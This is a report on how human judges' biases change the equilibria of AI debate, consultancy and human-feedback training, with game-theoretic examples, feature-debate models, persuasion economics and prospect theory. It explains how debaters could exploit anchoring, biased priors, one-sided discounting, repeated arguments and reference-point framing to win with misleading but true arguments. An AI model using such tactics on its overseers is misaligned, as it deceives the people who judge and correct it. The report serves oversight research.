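# How human judges' cognitive biases change the equilibria of AI debate and human-feedback training

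## Debate and human feedback as games with a human judge

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements. A person compares two answers from a language model, or decides which of two systems argued its case better, and a training algorithm adjusts the systems to produce more of what the person favoured. This approach suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a truthful summary or sound advice, but it also builds the person's mistakes into the training. Random mistakes cancel out over many judgements. Cognitive biases skew judgements in the same direction each time, so a system rewarded according to those judgements can increase its reward by exploiting the biases.

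The problem grows when the system knows more than the person judging it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human judgement useful in that situation. The effect of a judge's bias depends on how each method converts a verdict into a reward.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the human is a rater, someone who scores or compares a model's outputs to produce training data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure for simulated robots and Atari games. A policy, the trained rule that picks the system's actions, generates behaviour. A rater watches two clips of one to two seconds each and marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rater's choices, and the policy learns to maximise the predicted reward. The reward model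 gives each clip a score r and turns a pair of scores into the probability that the rater prefers the first:

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the rater's actual choices most probable.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the scheme to OpenAI's GPT-3, where the policy assigns probabilities to possible responses. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its outputs. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The last stage used a further 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the policy was trained to score well on the reward model's predictions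 of the raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term "direct-alignment algorithms" for methods that skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

Experiments use consultancy as a protocol to compare with debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed it as a worst-case variant of RLHF. A single expert argues for either the correct or the incorrect answer, assigned at random. The judge, who cannot read the source text, questions the expert and then gives a probability for each answer. The expert's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the assigned answer, whether or not that answer is correct.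 The score is 0 if the judge is certain of the assigned answer, −1 at even odds, and lower if the judge favours the other answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training a model to maximise its consultancy score as a simplified version of RLHF. In "open" consultancy, the baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the model first produces its own answer and then defends it.

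Debate adds an opponent. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents see a question and give answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is trained to maximise its probability of winning, typically through self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a learned model of the judge to decide most debates, much as a reward model stands in for human raters in RLHF.

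"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent names Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only that point, even though the full case for either destination branches into many others, such as climate and cost. If both agents choose their strongest arguments, the one branch they follow is evidence about the branches they did not explore.

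Irving and colleagues let the agents choose what to argue for, but many later experiments assign the sides. A debater's prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids conceding and adds that "winning the game is the primary objective".

In recursive oversight, AI assistants help the human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, the current model answers them, the person combines the subanswers, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved model then helps with the next round. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2018) described recursive reward modelling, in which each trained agent helps the user evaluate the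 next, more capable one. The human does a smaller share of the work at each step, but there is no outside standard of correctness, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the pieces.

### A small game and its equilibria

In game theory, the players are the parties who choose, a strategy is a player's plan, and a payoff is what a player receives once everyone has chosen. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss.

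Suppose two equally skilled debaters, A and B, each choose whether to argue honestly or mislead the judge. If they choose the same approach, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the result depends on the judge. The table shows each debater's chance of winning, in per cent, under a careful judge who picks the honest side 80% of the time and a biased judge who picks it 40% of the time.

| A's strategy | B's strategy | Careful judge (A, B) | Biased judge (A, B) |
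|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Honest | Misleading | 80, 20 | 40, 60 |
| Misleading | Honest | 20, 80 | 60, 40 |
| Misleading | Misleading | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The two debaters' chances of winning add up to 100%, and subtracting 50 from each makes the game zero-sum without affecting any choice. Under the careful judge, a debater is more likely to win by being honest, whatever the opponent does. Honesty wins 50% of the time rather than 20% if the opponent is honest, and 80% rather than 50% if the opponent misleads. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium has both debaters honest. Some recursive protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), are designed to make honesty dominant because the honest player then needs no special reply to each possible lie. Under the biased judge, misleading is dominant instead, and the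 only equilibrium has both debaters misleading.

The equilibrium switches from honesty to falsehood when the honest side's success rate falls below 50%. A bias that cuts that rate from 80% to 60% therefore changes many verdicts but not the equilibrium, while a smaller drop from 55% to 45% changes fewer verdicts but does switch the equilibrium. So evidence that a bias changes verdicts does not show that it makes falsehood the better strategy, and even proof that falsehood is the better strategy would not show that training will find it and keep it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees self-play will settle at an equilibrium. They described a possible cycle in which both agents learn honesty, forget how to expose lies, and then lose for a while to an agent that goes back to lying. Win rates would be a poor guide to the outcome, since equally matched debaters win half their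 debates in either equilibrium of the example.

The judge in this example makes no choices and is represented only by the 80 and the 40 in the payoff table. In models of debate, the judge is usually also a fixed rule, one that assigns a winner to each transcript. Giving the judge a bias therefore changes the payoffs, which changes the game the debaters are playing. One such biased rule comes from prospect theory, a model of choice in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than equal gains.

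Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analysed a game in which the judge chooses the decision rule that minimises error against the worst equilibrium the debaters might settle on. The debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict, not on the messages they send, so there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information about the right answer. The lowest error rate the judge can guarantee is therefore the rate without debate. This is a worst-case result about a perfectly rational judge, and Chen and colleagues say it is compatible with experiments in which debate helped. Their model does not include the assumption Irving and colleagues relied on, that a lie is harder to sustain than the truth.

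### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The case for debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In terms of the table, the honest side has to win more than half the time against the best available lie. They hoped that if it does, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium.

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the judge cannot see the photograph. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass, and the honest debater points out that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more surrounding facts, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the honest debater can reveal to the judge. The honest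 debater usually won in informal play.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that a refutation helps a debater only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues considered it an empirical question whether their claim holds in a given setting, and they worried especially about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than its logic. If an agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the rebuttal may need premises that the judge rejects. They suggested majority votes, better selection of judges, and training as possible remedies. They also expected strong debaters to learn strategies that affect this bias, which would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise. Their formal result, that optimal debate lets a judge with little computing time settle very hard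 problems, does not account for judges' mistakes because it assumes a judge who never errs.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) turned the claim into a question for experiments: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Language models of the time could not hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and the judge. Much of the difficulty is in establishing which strategy wins. People may lie badly because they dislike lying or have never practised it, so an honest debater's win over a poor liar is weak evidence about a trained model. They also wanted questions with known answers and plausible false alternatives, and debaters who know more than the judge. In one informal trial on a computer science question, even the judge who sat in on the debate, a layperson, believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood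 the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second trial, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who drops a bias once somebody exposes it would reach better verdicts than before, while one who wants their beliefs confirmed would reward debaters who confirm them. Debate might then work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it, though Irving and Askell call this threshold only an intuition. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has based part of its Alignment Project's research agenda on their questions.

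Michael and colleagues ran an all-human test of this kind, in which judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, they found no difference between the two protocols. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of debates the judge's initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%. This makes the study a clean test of argument, but judges with so little prior opinion about the answers had almost no opportunity to show belief bias.

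### Random and systematic error

Suppose three raters each err on 10% of comparisons, independently of one another. Their majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. With five such raters, the figure falls below 0.9%. Now suppose the three raters all err on the same 10% of comparisons. Their majority is then wrong 10% of the time, and adding a thousand more raters like them would not help. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each rater independently gets a certain kind of question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 64.8% of the time. Irving and Askell draw the same warning from Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that majority votes can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones and weakly bad judgements into worse ones.

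Random error also does not change the equilibria of the small game. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater responds uniformly at random. With that error rate, a careful judge would pick the honest side 77% of the time instead of 80%, and the biased judge 41% instead of 40%. Such noise moves every figure towards 50% but never past it. Their model of the rater has no term for a consistent lean towards one kind of clip, so the reward model would learn such a lean as a preference. A post from UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, says that enough sampling overcomes noise, but the only way to avoid a systematic error is to ask different questions.

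Training can make a systematic error matter far more than you would expect from its frequency. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six pixels in all to a fixed image classifier, which served as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels to 88.9%. Its mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, but debaters searching for winning moves will look for the weak spots of any fixed judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that mistakes in research by AI agents will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely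 to catch.

Several human biases are candidates for such weak spots:

- Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes.
- Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants.
- Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure or opinion on a later estimate.
- Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer of two answers of equal quality.
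- Order effects are changes in a verdict that come only from the sequence in which the judge meets the arguments.

These biases differ in whether they help the false side. If a coin flip decides who speaks last, an order effect favours honest and dishonest debaters equally often and acts like noise. Irving and colleagues suggested countering it with simultaneous statements or two debates with the order reversed. Verbosity bias rewards padding, which either side can supply. Confirmation bias is harder to balance out because it favours the false answer when the judge starts with a false belief, and judges who share the belief will share the error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues treat it as a general challenge for scalable oversight.

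## Debate models with a judge who misreads the evidence

In the small game, the judges' success rates of 80% and 40% were assumptions. A fuller model derives such rates from the evidence each side has and how the judge reads it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) develops such a model. Its judge interprets each piece of evidence correctly, so its results show what can go wrong even without a biased judge. The paper suggests studying a judge with a biased prior, meaning mistaken beliefs before the debate starts, but leaves this to future work. Its formulas still make it fairly easy to work out how such a judge would change the debate.

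### The debate game

In Kovařík and Carey's debate game, chance selects a state of the world and both debaters see it in full. They read the question, choose their answers simultaneously, and then take turns making arguments. The judge can run one check on the world before dividing a zero-sum reward between them. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher reward, and the debate error is the distance between that answer and the true one. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero whenever both debaters play equilibrium strategies, and ε-truth-promoting if the error is at most ε under the same condition.

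Feature debate is a simple version of this game. The world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on these features. A debater makes an argument by revealing the value of one feature. In a debate of N rounds, each debater makes N arguments, so the judge hears 2N. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for every possible world and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

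Debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. A false answer can therefore win only through a selection of true facts, so the model doesn't test Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Let b be the judge's final estimate, and let a₁ and a₂ be the debaters' answers. The first debater's payoff is

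|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second debater's payoff is the negative of this. If the judge ends at 0.7, for example, a debater who answered 0.6 gains 0.4 against an opponent who answered 0.2. Once the answers are fixed, the debater with the higher answer tries to raise b and the other tries to lower it. Under best play, b ends at one of two values, depending on who speaks second. It is lower if the debater arguing for the low answer has the last word, and higher if the other one does.

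Kovařík and Carey prove that if the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those between these two extreme beliefs. Averaged over the two speaking orders, a debater who answers outside the range does worse by the answer's distance from it, whatever the opponent answers, and all answers inside the range do equally well. The debate error can be as large as the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range.

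The debaters choose their answers according to the beliefs they can produce in the judge, regardless of the true answer, so their answers are accurate only if those beliefs are. The proof depends only on how the judge's final belief determines the payoffs, so it also applies to a judge whose beliefs are wrong. A bias changes which beliefs the debaters can produce, and therefore changes their optimal answers.

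### Questions that mislead an accurate judge

An N-round debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so neither can keep the judge from the truth. This guarantee can fail with just one more relevant feature. Kovařík and Carey construct questions about N + 1 features for which the worst-case error is 1, the maximum, and others for which the average error is one half.

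A question can be hard to debate because it is unfair, meaning that one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine work, and the judge initially gives each part a 50% chance of working. If all ten do work, the honest debater has to show the judge every one of them, while the opponent can fill its turns with irrelevant facts. After six rounds, the judge has seen six working parts and puts the chance that the other four all work at 1 in 16. Both debaters' best answer is then about 6%, although the true answer is 100%.

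Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether the number of working parts is odd, the judge stays at 50% until the last part is revealed, and 50% is the best answer for both debaters. A judge who expects working parts to be rare instead becomes confident in one answer, but switches to the other each time a working part is revealed.

The third problem is distracting evidence. A dishonest debater can reveal an unlikely defect, which sends the judge's estimate to zero until the honest debater reveals an equally unlikely fix. In harder versions, one such argument takes several turns to answer, so the honest debater can run out of turns before making its own case. Kovařík and Carey show that these failures occur in worst-case worlds and suggest that they might become the norm with a biased judge.

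Kovařík and Carey also propose a test based on speaking order. If reversing the order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This is because when the debaters give different answers within the optimal range, the second speaker gains a payoff equal to the gap between the answers. This advantage can be as large as the width of the range, and the worst-case error is at least half that width. Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring could instead favour the first speaker in real debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges were indeed more accurate when the true side spoke first (63% against 41%), whereas *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns because earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker.

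### When a biased prior matters

Kovařík and Carey propose modelling a biased judge by replacing the correct starting probabilities with different ones and calculating the payoffs from the resulting beliefs. The effect of this bias depends on how much uncertainty the debate can remove.

If the debaters have time to reveal every feature that determines the answer, the judge's prior is harmless. A judge who was 99% sure that the machine was broken will conclude that it works after seeing that all ten parts work. The only exception is a judge who assigned zero probability to the true state of the parts, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

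A biased prior also does limited damage when the debate narrows down the answer without settling it. Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and later features matter less and less. If L measures how strongly the answer can vary with the features, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the bound is 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/16 after sixteen. The proof rules out worlds that disagree with the revealed digits, so the same bound holds for any prior that leaves the true world possible.

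The prior matters most when the evidence only makes an answer more or less likely. Kovařík and Carey model this case on the log-odds scale, where a belief with probability p has the value ln(p/(1 − p)). Zero means 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%. An argument moves the judge by the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the revealed fact is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the arguments are independent given the answer, their effects add up:

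final log-odds = prior + evidence for − evidence against

The order in which debaters present their arguments has no effect, because the judge adds up the arguments and order doesn't change a sum. The two extreme beliefs are therefore the same, and in the only equilibrium, both debaters give the probability that the judge will end up with.

A biased prior adds a constant to this sum that no argument removes. If the true side has unlimited evidence and enough turns to present it, the evidence eventually outweighs the constant. If either runs out, the whole bias remains in the final log-odds.

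### A worked example

The figures in this example are this report's own calculations. Suppose the true side has two arguments, worth 2.0 and 1.5 in log-odds, and the false side has two, worth 1.0 and 0.5. Each debater has time to make both arguments, and the correct prior is even (zero log-odds).

| Judge | Final log-odds | Belief in the true side |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0 | 88% |
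| Prior shifted by −2.5 | −2.5 + 3.5 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| All evidence counted at half strength | 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.0 | 73% |
| True side's evidence counted at 40% | 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1 | 47.5% |

If the debaters argue for opposite answers and the judge picks the one that seems more probable, the true side wins in the first and third rows and loses in the other two. Counting all evidence at half strength makes the judge less confident but doesn't change the winner. Discounting only one side's evidence does change the winner, although the judge's final belief is close to 50%. In this example, the false side wins if the judge's prior shifts towards it by more than 2.0, or if the judge counts less than 43% of the true side's evidence.

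In feature debate, the debaters choose their own answers, so the judge's bias changes what they answer. The correct answer, based on all the evidence, is a probability of 88%, but both debaters answer 38% when the judge has the shifted prior. They agree with each other and with the judge, so there is no disagreement to signal the error. Reversing the speaking order doesn't reveal it either, because the sum stays the same. The test for last-mover advantage can therefore detect an unstable debate but not this kind of bias.

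Errors that are harmless alone can change the outcome in combination. A prior shift of −1.5 leaves the true side ahead, with final log-odds of 0.5, or a probability of 62%. If the same judge also counts all evidence at half strength, the final log-odds fall to −0.5, or 38%, and the true side loses.

Economists often describe such errors with a rule due to Grether, which gives separate weights to the prior and the new evidence. In log-odds form, it is

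final log-odds = α × prior + β × evidence

where "evidence" means the net evidence, for minus against. A judge who reasons correctly has α = β = 1. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, in which a person gives too little weight to what was already known, and a β below 1 means the person draws too weak a conclusion from new evidence. The judge who counts everything at half strength has β = 0.5. With an even prior, no positive value of β can change the winner, since it rescales the total without changing its sign.

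Grether's rule doesn't cover the other two errors in the table. A judge with a shifted prior may weigh the evidence perfectly but starts from the wrong odds. The parameter α can't represent this shift when the correct prior log-odds are zero, because it only multiplies them. The one-sided discount would need a different β for each side. It is also the closest of these errors to confirmation bias, since a judge who favours the false answer may discount arguments against it.

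### One advocate before a biased judge

In consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, a setting economists have studied as persuasion. In the standard model, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, a sender designs an investigation and a receiver sees the result before choosing an action. The sender can't hide the result.

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% probable, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor could design an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes guilt exactly 50% probable, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent. The judge understands the investigation and reasons correctly, but the prosecutor still gains from choosing its design.

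*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the model to receivers who make systematic mistakes. It considers receivers whose final belief, for a given prior, is a fixed distortion of the correct one. The sender's problem then has the same form as before, except that each correct belief leads to the action the receiver would take under the distorted one. This class includes receivers who follow Grether's rule, start with a different prior, or update correctly but overweight small probabilities when choosing an action.

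A judge who discounts one side's arguments one at a time doesn't fit this class, because the verdict depends on how the evidence is grouped. In the worked example, the four arguments together justify a belief of 88%, but this judge ends at 47.5%. If a single report combined them into net evidence of 2.0 for the true side, the same discount would reduce it to 0.8, a belief of 69%. The bias has so much effect because the case is presented as two opposing sets of arguments.

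De Clippel and Zhang show that receivers who reason badly aren't always easier to exploit. A person who never updates is impossible to persuade. If the sender wants the same action whatever the truth, receivers who stay too close to their prior are harder to persuade than those who reason correctly. But among distortions that never turn two different correct beliefs into the same distorted one (invertible distortions), no rule is better for the sender in every situation.

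In one example, an employee wants a manager to assign him to a new venture but fears that very good news will lead her to choose his colleague instead. His expected payoff is 0.25 if she reasons correctly and 0.30 if she gives 10% of the weight to her prior. Because she reacts less strongly, he can give her more accurate good news without losing the job. In another example, a buyer's bias against a product can make her better off. Without the bias, the seller recommends the product even when it is a fairly poor match, so she buys too often. The bias forces the seller to recommend only better matches.

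The buyer's bias works against the seller's aim, but a judge who already believes the advocate's claim needs less evidence. In *Whose Bias?*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2021) study law enforcement that pays to gather evidence for a conviction. They find that an innocent defendant always prefers an unbiased decision-maker to one who starts out too confident of guilt.

A single advocate can gain further power by splitting an investigation into steps. In Kobayashi (2026), *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, the sender can use two steps, and the receiver follows Grether's rule. For a prosecutor like the one above, splitting helps if the judge neglects base rates. The judge underweights the prior at every update, so even an uninformative first step moves the judge's belief in guilt towards 50%. With 30% guilty defendants, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the prosecutor can get about 76% of defendants convicted with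 the best one-step investigation. Adding an uninformative first step raises this to about 87%, again by this reference's own calculation.

Kobayashi proves that, under mild conditions, timing never affects the sender's best payoff if the receiver reaches the same belief whether evidence is presented together or in sequence. Grether's rule has this property exactly when α = 1. A judge whose only error is to count all evidence at half strength is therefore no easier to persuade in two steps than in one.

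Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, reach a different result for a conservative receiver, whose new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the correct one. If the old belief gets 80% of the weight, conclusive evidence of guilt raises a judge's belief in guilt from 30% to only 44%. Showing conclusive evidence again raises it to 55%, enough for a conviction. Both models describe someone who updates too little, but they differ on whether spreading out the evidence helps the advocate. An experiment that measures only how far judges move after one argument can't show which model fits them.

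Azrieli and Das also show that the sender's power over such a receiver is limited no matter how many steps there are. They contrast this with correlation neglect, where a receiver treats related evidence as independent and a sender can produce almost any belief. A debater could exploit this error by repeating an argument in new words. Feature debate prohibits repetition, but Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can block only repeated text, so the judge has to notice rephrased arguments. If both debaters can repeat themselves unnoticed, the side with the strongest single argument has the advantage, even if the other side has more evidence overall.

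### When competition cancels a bias

An opposing debater supplies the evidence that a single consultant leaves out. In the worked example, an unbiased judge who doesn't allow for missing evidence gives the true answer a probability of 97% after hearing only the true side and 18% after hearing only the false side. If a coin flip decides which side the consultant takes, the judge picks the right answer half the time, compared with every time in debate.

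A biased judge can reverse this comparison, so that debate does worse than consultancy. With the prior shifted by −2.5, the judge ends with 73% confidence in the true answer after hearing an honest consultant, but only 38% after a debate. Consultancy therefore gets this question right half the time, and debate never does. The result is the same for the judge who counts only 40% of the true side's evidence, who ends at 80% with an honest consultant and 47.5% with debate. A single constructed question can't show how often debate does worse, but it does show that an opponent won't always correct the judge.

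Legal economists have studied when competition between parties corrects a biased decision-maker. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, reviews several of their models. In the earliest, by Milgrom and Roberts, parties with sufficiently opposed interests reveal enough that even a naive decision-maker, who ignores their motives, reaches the decision that full information would support. This resembles a feature debate with enough rounds for either side to reveal everything relevant.

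*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi, 1996) adds a jury with a biased prior and makes evidence costly. The jury estimates p, which represents the defendant's liability, from evidence that works like coin flips. Each flip favours the plaintiff with probability p, and each side pays for its flips but shows only the favourable ones. The jury mistakes the flips it sees for a random sample, and its prior acts like extra flips counted before the trial.

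A simplified version of the model shows how the bias can disappear. Let A be the total count in the plaintiff's favour and B the total in the defendant's favour, both including the prior. The jury's estimate is A/(A + B). If a flip costs c, a favourable one costs the plaintiff c/p on average and the defendant c/(1 − p). Each side adds evidence until the gain from one more favourable flip equals its cost:

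Plaintiff: B/(A + B)² = c/p

Defendant: A/(A + B)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives A/B = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate is exactly p. If p = 0.6 and c = 0.0024, the totals are 60 favourable flips for the plaintiff and 40 for the defendant. A prior worth 20 extra flips for the plaintiff changes neither total, because the plaintiff cancels the bias by producing 40 favourable flips instead of 60. But if the prior is worth 70, the plaintiff produces no evidence, the defendant can't profitably make up the whole difference, and the estimate rises to about 65%. Froeb and Kobayashi's result therefore holds only if both sides produce evidence.

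Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino made the bias multiplicative instead of additive and found that competition no longer removed the jury's initial bias and could even make it worse. The simplified model also shows why a multiplicative bias can survive. If the jury counts each favourable flip for the plaintiff at 40% of its value, the plaintiff's evidence becomes less effective, but the reward for producing more of it also falls. The two sides still produce evidence in the ratio p/(1 − p), and the jury's estimate falls from 60% to 37.5%.

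The result that a biased prior cancels out may not carry over to AI debate, because it depends on the favoured side spending less on evidence. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, where arguments take almost no effort to produce, the favoured debater has no reason to present less evidence. Both sides use their strongest arguments, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, and the prior keeps its full effect on the log-odds. More turns help only if the true side still has more unused evidence than the false side.

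The judge in all these models follows a fixed rule, but Botelho lets the court choose whether to rely on a neutral expert, on one or both parties, or on its own prior. The parties respond to what they know about that prior, which also affects the result of the trial. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare an estimate based on each party's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator's average, and find that neither method is always better.

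Competition can also create bias. In *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each party offers an interpretation of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger reward if it does, and in equilibrium the court's decisions favour the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. The bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits. A debate that rewards every winner equally doesn't create this bias, because extreme claims no longer bring a larger reward.

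## Judges who overweight small risks and dislike losses

A judge can believe exactly what the evidence supports and still pick the worse side. Many debates are about what to do, and a decision depends on both how probable the possible outcomes are and how the judge values them. In expected utility theory, the standard model in economics, a person multiplies the utility of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) list several ways real choices regularly depart from this model. Their cumulative prospect theory, a revision of their 1979 prospect theory, accounts for most of these departures with two functions.

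### How the theory values a gamble

The theory divides a choice into two phases. The person first frames the options, which includes settling on a reference point, the outcome that counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The person then gives each option a value and picks the highest. If x is the distance from the reference point, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for a loss

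The exponent 0.88 gives diminishing sensitivity: the step from 0 to 10 matters more than the step from 100 to 110. The factor 2.25 is loss aversion. A gain of 10 has a value of 7.6, and a loss of 10 has a value of −17.1. (KTO, a method for training language models, borrows the shape of this function.)

The weighting function turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

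Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These four numbers are the median estimates from the 1992 experiment, and Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, give them as typical values. The formula produces the following weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
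| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

People judge probabilities relative to impossibility and certainty, so a change in probability matters most near 0% or 100%. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the difference between 99% and 100% affects choices more than the difference between 10% and 11%.

With several gains or several losses, the weighting function applies to cumulative probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, you roll a die and win its number in dollars if it is even, or lose that amount if it is odd. The $6 prize gets the weight w(1/6), because the chance of winning at least $6 is 1/6. The chance of winning at least $4 is 1/3, so the $4 prize gets the additional weight, w(1/3) − w(1/6). Losses work the same way, starting from the largest. The 1979 version of the theory weighted each outcome separately, so it could predict that a person would choose a gamble over one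 that was plainly better, which the cumulative version rules out.

### A debate over two plans

Suppose two debaters argue over whether to adopt plan R or plan S. Plan R gives +10 with 99% probability and −150 with 1% probability, for an average of +8.4. Plan S gives +5 for certain. Both debaters describe the plans accurately, and the judge believes them. The values below are this reference's calculations from the 1992 medians.

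If the judge's reference point is 0, the value of R is

0.912 × 10^0.88 − 0.0397 × 2.25 × 150^0.88 = 6.9 − 7.3 = −0.4

and the value of S is 5^0.88 = 4.1. If the reference point is 10, the likely result of R is no change and the unlikely one is a loss of 160, while S is a certain loss of 5.

| Reference point | Value of R | Value of S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 4.1 | S |
| 10 | −7.8 | −9.3 | R |

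R loses in the first row because the judge overweights the 1% risk. A judge with the same value function who took the probabilities at face value would value R at 5.7 and choose it. A judge who overweighted the risk but had no loss aversion would value R at 3.7 and still choose S.

The reference point changes the prospect-theory judge's verdict only when the chance of the −150 is between about 0.3% and 1.3%. With a reference point of 0, this judge accepts R only if the chance is below about 0.3%. With a reference point of 10, the threshold is about 1.3%. A judge who maximises the average outcome accepts R up to 3.1%. Between 1.3% and 3.1%, the prospect-theory judge therefore chooses S with either reference point, although R has the higher average.

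S is the wrong verdict if the debaters were arguing about which plan has the better average outcome, but if they were arguing about which plan the judge should want, some aversion to a rare disaster may be a considered preference that an overseer ought to respect. A preference that reverses when someone describes the same outcomes from a different starting point is harder to defend.

### Choosing the reference point as a debating move

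The advocate for R can win by getting the judge to see +10 as the normal result: "The budget already assumes 10, so plan S throws away half of it for certain." The advocate for S can answer that the organisation has nothing today and that S guarantees a gain. Both statements can be true, so neither debater has a lie to refute. It therefore doesn't help here if lies are harder to defend than to expose, as Irving and colleagues hope.

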